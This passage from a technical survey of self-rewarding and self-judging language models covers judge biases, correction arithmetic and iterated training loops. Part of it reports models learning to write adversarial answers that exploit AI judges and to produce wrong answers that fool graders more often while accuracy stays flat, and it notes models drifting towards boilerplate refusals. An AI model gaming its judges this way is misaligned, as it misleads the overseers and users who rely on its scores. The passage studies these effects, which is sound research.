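If the highest and lowest averages are equal, Yuan and colleagues discard the prompt. Such ties can eliminate most of the data. When they repeated the experiment without the 1,630 judging examples, the model sometimes failed to give a valid score, and the scores it did give were mostly 4s. The two rounds of self-training had only 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment, and the models still improved, but much less.

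Averaging reduces the number of ties, but some of the pairs it creates may only reflect noise. If all four rice answers deserve a 4, a single stray 5 among the twelve scores is enough to make one of them the winner, and DPO then trains the model to prefer that answer even though it is no better than the others.

A preference for long answers is a more systematic problem. In the ICML version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues print two answers about taking better smartphone photos that list the same eight tips in nearly the same words. The most obvious difference is that the winner adds a closing summary paragraph. Over the three models, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552.

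*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a successor by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, changes how the script picks the pair. It treats answers with similar scores as equally good and prefers the shortest. The preferred answer is the shortest one whose score lies between

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\max}$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores and $\rho$ sets how wide the top group is. The rejected answer is the longest one in a bottom group of the same width. With $\rho = 0.25$, the top group in the rice example starts at 3.83. Both A and C qualify, and A wins because it is shorter. Only D is in the bottom group, so the pair becomes A over D. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the original rule.

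### Results after each round

Yuan and colleagues count training on human data as the first round, so M1 has not yet learned from its own scores. M2 and M3 each add a round of self-training. The table's baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers.

| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0: wins against GPT-4 Turbo, % | Not reported | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
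| Wins and losses against the baseline, % | – | 30.5 / 30.9 | 49.2 / 14.5 | 62.5 / 9.8 |
| MT-Bench: score for multi-turn conversations, out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judging: agreement with human rankings of answer pairs, % | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K: grade-school mathematics, % | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

GPT-4 graded the first three measures. For the comparisons with the baseline, it judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a disagreement between its two verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote which, and they too found that each model had a larger advantage over the baseline than the one before. This makes it less likely that the gains only reflect GPT-4's preferences, but the test was small, and people may also favor longer answers. A fourth round raised the AlpacaEval win rate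 to 23.0%, a smaller gain than in earlier rounds.

The judging results are more secure in one respect, because the model's judgments were compared with human rankings it had not seen. But 13.6 of the 16.6 points of improvement came from the human-ranked judging examples used to train M1, and the two rounds of self-training added the other 3.0. Those rounds included no new judging examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions generally.

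The self-training rounds brought no clear benefit on tests with fixed answers. Between M1 and M3, scores fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and stayed flat on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts were mostly unrelated to these tests, which is a reasonable explanation. They conclude that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

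### Self-Judge: a separate judge trained with reference answers

*Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) trains a separate model to judge answers, so that the system can withhold those likely to be poor. The judge predicts a score $z$ for each answer, and the system shows the answer only if $z$ reaches a chosen threshold.

The training scores come from the model whose answers need judging. It answers an instruction from a dataset that includes a reference answer, then rates its own answer from 1 to 10 with access to the reference. For the rice question, it would only have to detect that "go by the smell" doesn't match a reference that gives a number of days. The rating is then adjusted using a measure of how similar the two answers are in meaning. The judge must work without references once it is in use, so a teacher that can see them guides its training.

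This needs no human quality scores, but the reference answers bring in outside information that Self-Rewarding's loop doesn't have. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another approach, Self-Taught Evaluators, which constructs a better and a worse answer to each instruction, then trains the judge on reasoning that picks the answer meant to be better.

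Ye and Ng measured success by agreement with GPT-4. When their judges ranked 95 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Kendall's τ with GPT-4's ranking was 0.63, so the judges and GPT-4 put about four out of five pairs of models in the same order. Having a judge choose the best of 32 answers from WizardLM-13B, a chat model, raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 12.0 to 15.9 without further training of WizardLM. GPT-4 was also the grader in that test, so these results show that the judge learned to predict GPT-4's preferences, but not whether those preferences were right.

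### Training the judge and the answerer together

In Self-Rewarding, each round trains the model to answer but not to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* warns that a judge that doesn't improve may stop providing useful feedback or become easy to exploit. To prevent this, it adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgements.

The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one eleven times. The method trains the judge on the answer whose scores vary the most. A meta-judge sees pairs of that answer's judgements alongside the original rubric and decides which judgement in each pair is more accurate, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. A script converts the results into Elo ratings, and the judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a DPO pair. The meta-judge also preferred long judgements, so the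 researchers dropped pairs in which the winning judgement was too long.

Meta-Rewarding first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on examples of judging from Self-Rewarding, so human rankings still played a part. Over four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, again graded by GPT-4, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. Self-Rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the meta-judge. Meta-Rewarding's lead over Self-Rewarding after each round was 0.9, 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0 points, which is too uneven to estimate reliably what training the judge adds.

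*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts self-rewarding to mathematics, where the original method did poorly, by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each one. A separate, frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model uses the rubric to score the answers. Training alternates between the two tasks every 50 steps. It rewards answers for scoring well, and rubrics for producing a large gap between the scores of a better and a worse answer. To get such pairs without labels, the method can treat a recent answer as better than one from earlier in training. This assumes that the model is improving, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

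The rubrics became more specific over time. For one geometry problem, 80% of the marks went to a criterion that included the expected answer, an area of 144. This made the small judge's job much easier, since it only had to look for that number, but a wrong answer in the rubric would lead the judge to reward wrong solutions.

EvoLM averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers, compared with 67.5% when Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics without being trained to do so. Two coding tests account for the whole difference, since the average of the other ten fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, EvoLM scored 42.2%, below the 45.9% for untrained rubrics. Its rubrics scored 46.0% at telling good answers from bad, compared with 36.6% for GPT-4.1's, and the headline claim of a 25.7% improvement is the relative gain between those scores.

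Better judging did not reliably lead to better answers in these experiments. Skywork-RM-V2, a conventional reward model, scored 86.4% on the same judging test, but training with it gave an average of only 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks. Replacing EvoLM's small judge with a 14B model raised the judging score from 46.0% to 67.6% but left the answers about as good as before. *Grad2Reward* (2026) also found little advantage in a larger judge. A 1.5B model did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers as when models of up to 30B judged them.

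### Checking the gains with correct answers

An AI grader is a weak check on a model trained by an AI judge if the grader and the judge reward the same things. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial answers, which exploit the judge's weaknesses. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular AI-graded benchmark.

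Mathematics offers a better test because the answers can be checked. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, before training. Reinforcement learning with rewards from an AI judge that saw no reference answers raised its score to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with rewards from the answer key. With random rewards, it scored 72.8%.

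*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite result from a loop much closer to Self-Rewarding. A 4B Qwen3 model judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained on the resulting DPO pairs, while Zhou measured its accuracy with a hidden answer key. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. After training, the model's wrong answers also fooled judges from other companies more often. Google's Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the models could reason step by step, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy shrank from 74 points to between 9 and 13.

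## How reliable is a model's judgement of its own answers?

Selection helps only if the judge picks the better answer more often than a coin toss would. Suppose a model answers a question twice, each answer is right with probability 0.6, and the two are independent. Both answers are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, and in those cases it makes no difference which one the judge picks. In the remaining 0.48, one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the judge picks the right one with probability $q$, the accuracy of the selected answer is

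$$0.36 + 0.48q$$

A judge that guesses ($q = 0.5$) gives an accuracy of 0.60, the same as no selection at all. A judge with $q = 0.7$ raises accuracy to about 0.70, and one with $q = 0.4$ lowers it to about 0.55. A perfect judge reaches only 0.84, because in some pairs both answers are wrong.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap. For a model $f$ that writes the answers and a model $g$ that judges them, they define it as

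$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of $f$'s answers, $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that $g$ gives an answer, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The first term is therefore the accuracy of the selected answers. In self-selection, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap in the example is $0.48(q - 0.5)$, which is almost 10 points when $q$ is 0.7.

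The answers also have to vary. If the model gives the same answer every time, the 0.48 falls to zero and the quality of the judge makes no difference. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few mistakes are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 0.096 out of a possible 0.4, or 24%.

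### When is checking easier than answering?

Self-selection assumes that a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song and colleagues tested this on base models from several families, with 128 sampled answers to each question. On school and competition mathematics, the medium and large models usually gained accuracy from self-selection, though often only a few points. The smallest models generally gained nothing. Llama-2 7B and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 solved some of the problems, but their gains were zero or negative with nearly every judging prompt. When models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score, the relative gain grew steadily with pretraining compute.

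A model may not have learned to check answers to a task even when checking them is easy in principle. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but selection didn't help every model on 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and gained 17 points from selection, while the 7B version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models have seen many worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few of sudoku.

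The result was the opposite for trivia questions. On Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model from 0.5B to 72B. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so asking it to check its answer helps very little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that explanation. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it, and when training moved on to other material, they could still confirm the fact after they could no longer supply it. A model can therefore, at some points in training, recognise a fact that it can't recall.

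GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern when asked about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If shown one of each, it would accept only the right score in about 70% of cases and only the false one in about 2%.

These two results are compatible, because the false scores came from the researchers. In self-selection, the wrong candidate is one that the model has just produced and so finds likely, which should make it harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-selection, but they found that models trained on a new answer to an old question began to give the new answer while still accepting the old one. A judge in that state would approve outdated advice.

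### Preference for its own text

A judge that chooses its own answer over another model's may be right, so a high rate of self-votes doesn't prove bias. Researchers also need a separate measure of answer quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract a "gold" judgement from the score that the judge gives its own answer, and treat the difference as bias. Others test only cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse.

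Early work tied models' bias towards their own text to self-recognition, the ability to tell that text from someone else's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to recognise their own news summaries and found that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. They took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

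Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge often gets a comparison wrong for a duller reason. If it couldn't answer the question, it probably can't judge the answers either, and it will vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Their control keeps the question and the better answer, and replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The measure of self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

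$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older methods measured was left.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own inferior answer, % | Excess over other models' inferior answers, points | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
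| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.8 | 10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |

On the summarisation task, which repeats the test of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 rated other models' poor summaries more leniently than its own. This weakens the claim of self-preference on this test, but doesn't affect the finding that models can learn to recognise their own text. The remaining bias is concentrated in the larger models, where it is substantial.

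Newer judges also favour their own answers, even on criteria that leave little room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or a piece of code passes a test. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, they measured how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own answer than an unrelated model's. On instruction-following, most judges passed both about equally often. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 1.8 times. GPT-5's ratio looks so extreme partly because it rarely made mistakes, judging 97% of the tests correctly. Difficulty also explains some of the effect. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to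 between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty bands where it could be measured. The true ratio may be lower still, because this control is looser than Roytburg and colleagues', which holds the question fixed.

Where the criteria are a matter of opinion, a model's verdicts have to be compared with those of people or other judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve judges with human choices on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did. Some judges do the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B marked its own answers down slightly, and *UDA* (2025) found biases from −38% to +90% among judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark, measured against the other judges' ratings.

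Self-preference depends partly on what the judge is told about authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), it disappeared when the judges had no information about who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a similar effect with names. When GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was, it linked its own name with good words about as often as a rival's. When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured its own name more than 90% of the time, and when told it was the rival, it favoured the rival almost every time. This was a word-association task, so it is weak evidence about judging text, but it suggests that beginning a judging prompt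 with "here is your answer" is a bad idea. Hiding the author does not fully remove the bias. The judging prompt that Pombal and colleagues print for instruction-following names no author, yet several of their judges still showed self-preference.

In most of the self-alignment loops described so far, the same model wrote all the candidates. If the judge overrates them all equally, their ranking doesn't change, and neither do the preference pairs. Overrating does matter when the developer keeps every answer above a fixed score, or uses the score as a reward, as in SIGMA. In those cases, a model that wrongly passes its own failures makes the same error that Pombal and colleagues measured.

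Letting a model write its own test can also inflate its score. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate them into English and score the translations. Each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark. When an independent metric did the scoring, each model still tended to rank higher on its own passages than on the others', by 0.1 to 0.2 of a rank on average. When the model also did the scoring, the advantage was 0.3 to 0.6 of a rank. The effect was clearest in languages the models write poorly, where each relies on a few stock patterns. In SAO and SIGMA, the model both writes the questions and judges the answers, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence of improvement.

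### Preference for a position or a letter

A model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Showing it the same pair again in the opposite order tests for this. A model that judges only the content should pick the same answer both times, so picking the same position instead suggests that it is responding to the order.

Mikhailov and colleagues ran this test on all twelve of their judges.

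| Judge | First slot wins both times, % | Second slot wins both times, % | Verdict unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 1.5 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 1.1 | 86.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0 | 4.2 | 64.8 |

The strongest models now show little position bias, though GPT-5 leans slightly towards the second answer. Small models still show it, and they are the ones researchers can most easily afford to train on their own verdicts. The last column shows that even Gemini changed its verdict on about one pair in eight, mostly without favouring either slot, so its verdicts on those pairs are close to guesses.

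If the first answer is always called A, swapping the answers can't show whether the judge favours the first position or the letter. To separate the two, you need another run that keeps the order and exchanges the letters. The distinction rarely matters for selection, because neither preference has anything to do with quality. If the script assigns positions at random, the bias pulls $q$ towards 0.5 and wastes data. If it always puts the newest model's answer first, for example, the bias favours one kind of answer and training will reinforce that preference.

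### Preference for length

The effect of length is harder to test because a longer answer can be better. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judges' choices with people's. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%, so people share most of the judges' apparent preference for length. On overall quality, judges and people agreed when the two answers were of similar length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers also differ in content, so length alone may not explain this difference.

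A cleaner method is to vary an answer's length while keeping its correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics problem, they took a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the right answer nearly three times as long. A sound judge should prefer the right answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model did far better when the right answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring the short wrong answer above the long right one, because their developers had overcorrected by training them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers.

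The same researchers found that the reward models preferred confident wording. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a right answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Training a model with such a judge rewards it for not expressing uncertainty.

### Can a model correct itself?

In self-correction, a model reviews one of its answers and changes it if necessary. In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

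Simple arithmetic shows why a good model can lose by this. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the chance that the review repairs a wrong answer, and $c$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after the review is

$$a - ac + (1 - a)r$$

and it rises only if $(1 - a)r$ is greater than $ac$. When 90% of the first answers are right, the model has to repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A model that repairs 30% and spoils 5% sounds useful, but it takes accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

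Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are not consistently better judges of their own answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped in Zhou's experiment with school mathematics. But when Roytburg and colleagues had their judges reason before voting, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, notably for the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on instruction-following. Davidson and colleagues found that more effort made little difference to how accurately GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 checked facts overall, though it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements.

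This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps a model work things out. Working through a long calculation gives the model a second way to reach the answer, and the two results can differ, but it has no second way to reach a basketball score it has forgotten. None of the three newer experiments had a model revise its own answer, so they test only the judging half of self-correction.

### Why asking again doesn't find a shared mistake

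Sampling the judge several times and taking the majority seems a cheap way to improve it. Whether it works depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Go back to the pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, and suppose the judge is right 70% of the time on every pair, with fresh luck at each attempt. The majority of three verdicts is then right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

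and the accuracy of the selected answer rises from about 0.70 to 0.74. Now suppose instead that the judge is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 30%. Its average is the same, but three verdicts, or three hundred, leave it at 70%. On a pair where the judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is worse than a single verdict, at 35%.

Errors that the answerer and the judge share are fixed, so judging again doesn't remove them. Suppose the model picked up from its pretraining text the false idea that cooked rice is safe as long as it smells fine. That belief leads it to answer "go by the smell" and then to approve that answer. Both steps use the same parameters, so the second is hardly an independent check. All the candidate answers are also likely to repeat the mistake, which leaves no right answer to select. Repeated verdicts will agree with each other, so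 the model will appear confident in the wrong answer.

Asking the judge for its reasons doesn't expose the mistake either. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human choice, Mikhailov and colleagues showed its explanation to people who could not see the answers. These readers could tell which answer the judge had chosen in 87% of cases. Only 2% of the explanations pointed to the answer that people had chosen. The explanations argued coherently for the wrong answer, so a developer who checks only that the reasoning supports the verdict will miss most of these errors.

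### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The simplest remedy for position bias is order swapping, in which the model judges each pair of answers in both orders and the pair is discarded if the verdicts disagree. This removes most of the effect of position, but it doubles the compute needed for judging and discards a lot of data when the judge is weak. It does not correct errors caused by length, confident wording or a false belief, because these affect the verdict in either order.

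Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. A single model can provide some variety if its checks are worded differently. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three such checks by the same model, which raised the gap for Qwen-2 72B from 2.5 points with the best single check to 3.7. Using different models adds more variety. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and a smaller part came from using different families.

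Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with people. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict against the human choice. Their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge. The human choices may sometimes be wrong, since one person labelled each pair and a second only reviewed it, but the result fits what Davidson and colleagues found on stock prices. There, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. Using a panel of outside models also gives up part of the aim of self-alignment, because the training signal no longer comes from the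 model itself.

Developers can train the judge instead. That usually requires the human preferences that self-alignment is meant to avoid, and Fein and colleagues found in their tests of reward models that correcting one bias can create its opposite. They propose a fix that needs few labels. It finds the direction in the judge's internal activations that separates, say, long answers from short ones, and subtracts it before the judge computes a score. This reduced the biases towards length, position and confident wording. It was much less effective against sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and against bias towards particular models' writing styles, the closest bias to self-preference that the researchers measured.

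An outside check is the only one of these remedies that can catch a mistake the model is sure of. Code can be run, a sum can be compared with an answer key, and the question about rice can be checked on a food-safety authority's page. Where such a check exists, it is better to use it than to ask a model to judge, since GPT-5's few errors in judging code heavily favoured its own work. But a program checks only what someone thought to test, and a reference page can be out of date. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact, sound advice and sensible refusals, can't be checked in these ways. For those qualities, a person usually reads a sample of the model's verdicts, which is human annotation on a smaller scale.

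## Does the model keep improving when the loop is repeated?

After one round of self-training, the new model can write and judge the data for the next. If it does either job better than the old model, the next round starts from better examples and the gains can compound, but so can mistakes. Yuan and colleagues ran Self-Rewarding for a few rounds. It won more comparisons after each one, but by a smaller margin each time.

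### Repeating Self-Align

Dromedary's base model answered all its training questions before any fine-tuning. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, splits the questions into batches instead. The model answers one batch with the principles and some worked examples in its prompt, the developer fine-tunes it on those answers, and the fine-tuned model answers the next batch. This helps only if fine-tuning makes the model better at writing training answers. In a preliminary test with worked examples in both models' prompts, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers on 42 questions and the base model's on 30, with 8 ties.

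The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and 7,500 questions. At first, they put the same five worked examples in every prompt. Two of the five were polite refusals, and after three rounds 60.4% of the model's answers resembled "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to…". The researchers then built a pool of 48 examples and drew four at random for each batch. People wrote about half of the pool, ChatGPT wrote the rest, and people revised all of it. The share of such answers fell to 23.4%. The greater variety may not explain the whole drop, because the new pool also cut the share of refusals among the examples from 40% to about 10%. With both sets, refusals were more common in the model's answers than in the examples.

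The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and a set of about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH). In the "easy first" runs, the researchers sorted the questions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, and started with those whose answers the model found most probable.

| Rounds | TruthfulQA, random order | TruthfulQA, easy first | HHH, random order | HHH, easy first |
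|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | – | 70.5 | – |
| 3 | 43.1 | 44.9 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 |

Repetition helped on TruthfulQA. On HHH, the best result was only about two questions better than a single round, and random order lowered the score. The clearest gain was in open-ended answers, where the finished method won 45.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval's helpfulness questions, versus 32.0% for one round with the same pool. Some of that gain may come from the ordering.

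Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the model's open-ended answers got worse while its multiple-choice scores mostly held up. The researchers think this happened because the model's output probabilities narrowed. A narrower distribution can still rank the right option first, but it gives the model less to draw on when writing a full answer. Answers did become shorter in the late rounds. When the researchers gave the model four options with no question, the probability that it would end its output rose from 8.4% to 28.6% by the fifth of seven rounds, and they use this rise as a signal to stop the loop. Their other evidence, a two-thirds fall in the combined probability of the 100 least likely next tokens, is weaker because that probability was around $10^{-13}$ to begin with, so the fall could hardly affect what the model writes.

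### Larger models gain for longer

In *I-SHEEP*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop on six sizes of Qwen-1.5. In each round, the current model wrote 10,000 instructions with answers and scored them, and a script discarded the low-scoring ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. Only the data carried over between rounds, so parameter changes did not accumulate.

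The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

| Model size | Round 1 | Best result | Best round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.53 | 16.27 | 2 | 13.68 (round 3) |
| 4B | 19.41 | 19.78 | 2 | 18.85 (round 3) |
| 7B | 28.47 | 30.13 | 2 | 29.21 (round 3) |
| 14B | 28.84 | 30.87 | 2 | 30.13 (round 3) |
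| 32B | 33.46 | 36.41 | 3 | 33.83 (round 4) |
| 72B | 35.67 | 44.55 | 5 | 42.33 (round 6) |

The 4B model's gain amounts to two of IFEval's 541 prompts. Only the 72B model improved much. Liang and colleagues also checked whether it had improved only because it saw more data. Training once on 20,000 or 30,000 self-written examples gave 39.4% and 38.1% respectively, while three rounds gave 41.2%, so the gain from repetition did not come from more data alone.

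The results also depended on how the model assessed its own answers. After three rounds, the 72B model scored 37.5% with no self-assessment, 37.7% when it rated only the quality of its answers, 39.9% when it rated only whether they followed the instruction, and about 41% when it rated both. The differences were small in the first round and grew later, as one would expect if each round's filtering affects the model that writes the next round's data.

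Results on other tests are less favourable. The 72B model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.43 to 7.97 by the third round, then dropped to 5.45 in the fourth. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, and the fall came mostly in the second. Liang and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, which contains only single exchanges. The earlier rise is also less impressive given that one pass of ordinary Self-Instruct scored 7.82. A developer who tracked only IFEval would have continued to the fifth round and released a model that had become much worse at follow-up questions.

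### What a rising accuracy score can hide

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for this kind of hidden loss. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and a coding test. Each model first trained on the dataset's own answers. In later rounds it sampled 50 answers per problem and trained on the correct ones, on pairs of correct and incorrect ones with DPO, or by alternating between these two methods. This isn't self-alignment in the strict sense, because an answer key decided which answers were correct. But that makes the result more informative here, since errors by a judge can't explain what went wrong.

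Accuracy rose on every task and levelled off after four or five rounds. When Mistral-7B alternated between the two kinds of training, for example, its accuracy on GSM8K with one attempt per problem (pass@1) rose from 61.8% to 72.8%. Wu and colleagues then took the problems that Mistral-7B had newly learned to solve and gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. This result means little on multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses will usually include the right option, but lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics. The later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for training that moves probability towards outputs the model already favoured, whether or not they are right. Here, training with an answer key moved probability towards right answers.

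Meanwhile, the model's answers became more alike. Wu and colleagues compared the wording, the meaning and, for mathematics, the equations in 50 answers to each problem. All three kinds of diversity fell from round to round, among both correct and incorrect answers. Pass@1 does not measure this loss. For example, a model might get six of ten attempts right using three different methods before training, and nine right using a single method afterward. Its accuracy would have risen, but it would have no other method to try on problems where that one fails.

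To test for this, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K's school problems and tested it on algebra from the harder MATH dataset. Accuracy fell when training included imitation of correct answers. It rose with DPO alone, but the gap between easy and hard problems widened. They measured the gap as

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

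and concluded that DPO had improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The measure alone can't establish that. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on level 1 and from 20% to 22% on level 5, disparity goes up although both groups have improved.

When a model makes its own training data, the data is still likely to drift towards easy problems. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports an experiment with models that handle images as well as text. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the self-generated training examples came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest.

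### A theory of why repetition should help

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers mathematical guarantees for the repeated loop. Its reward is the log-probability that the current model $p_t$ gives an answer, and this has a simple consequence. Put that reward into the formula for the best possible model under the RLHF objective, with $p_t$ as the reference, and the result is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

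Suppose the model gives "go by the smell" a probability of 0.6 and "keep it for a set number of days" a probability of 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the probability of whichever answer starts out more likely approaches 1. Here that answer is the bad advice, "go by the smell", and its probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96.

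The theory measures how far a model is from this kind of certainty by its policy condition number:

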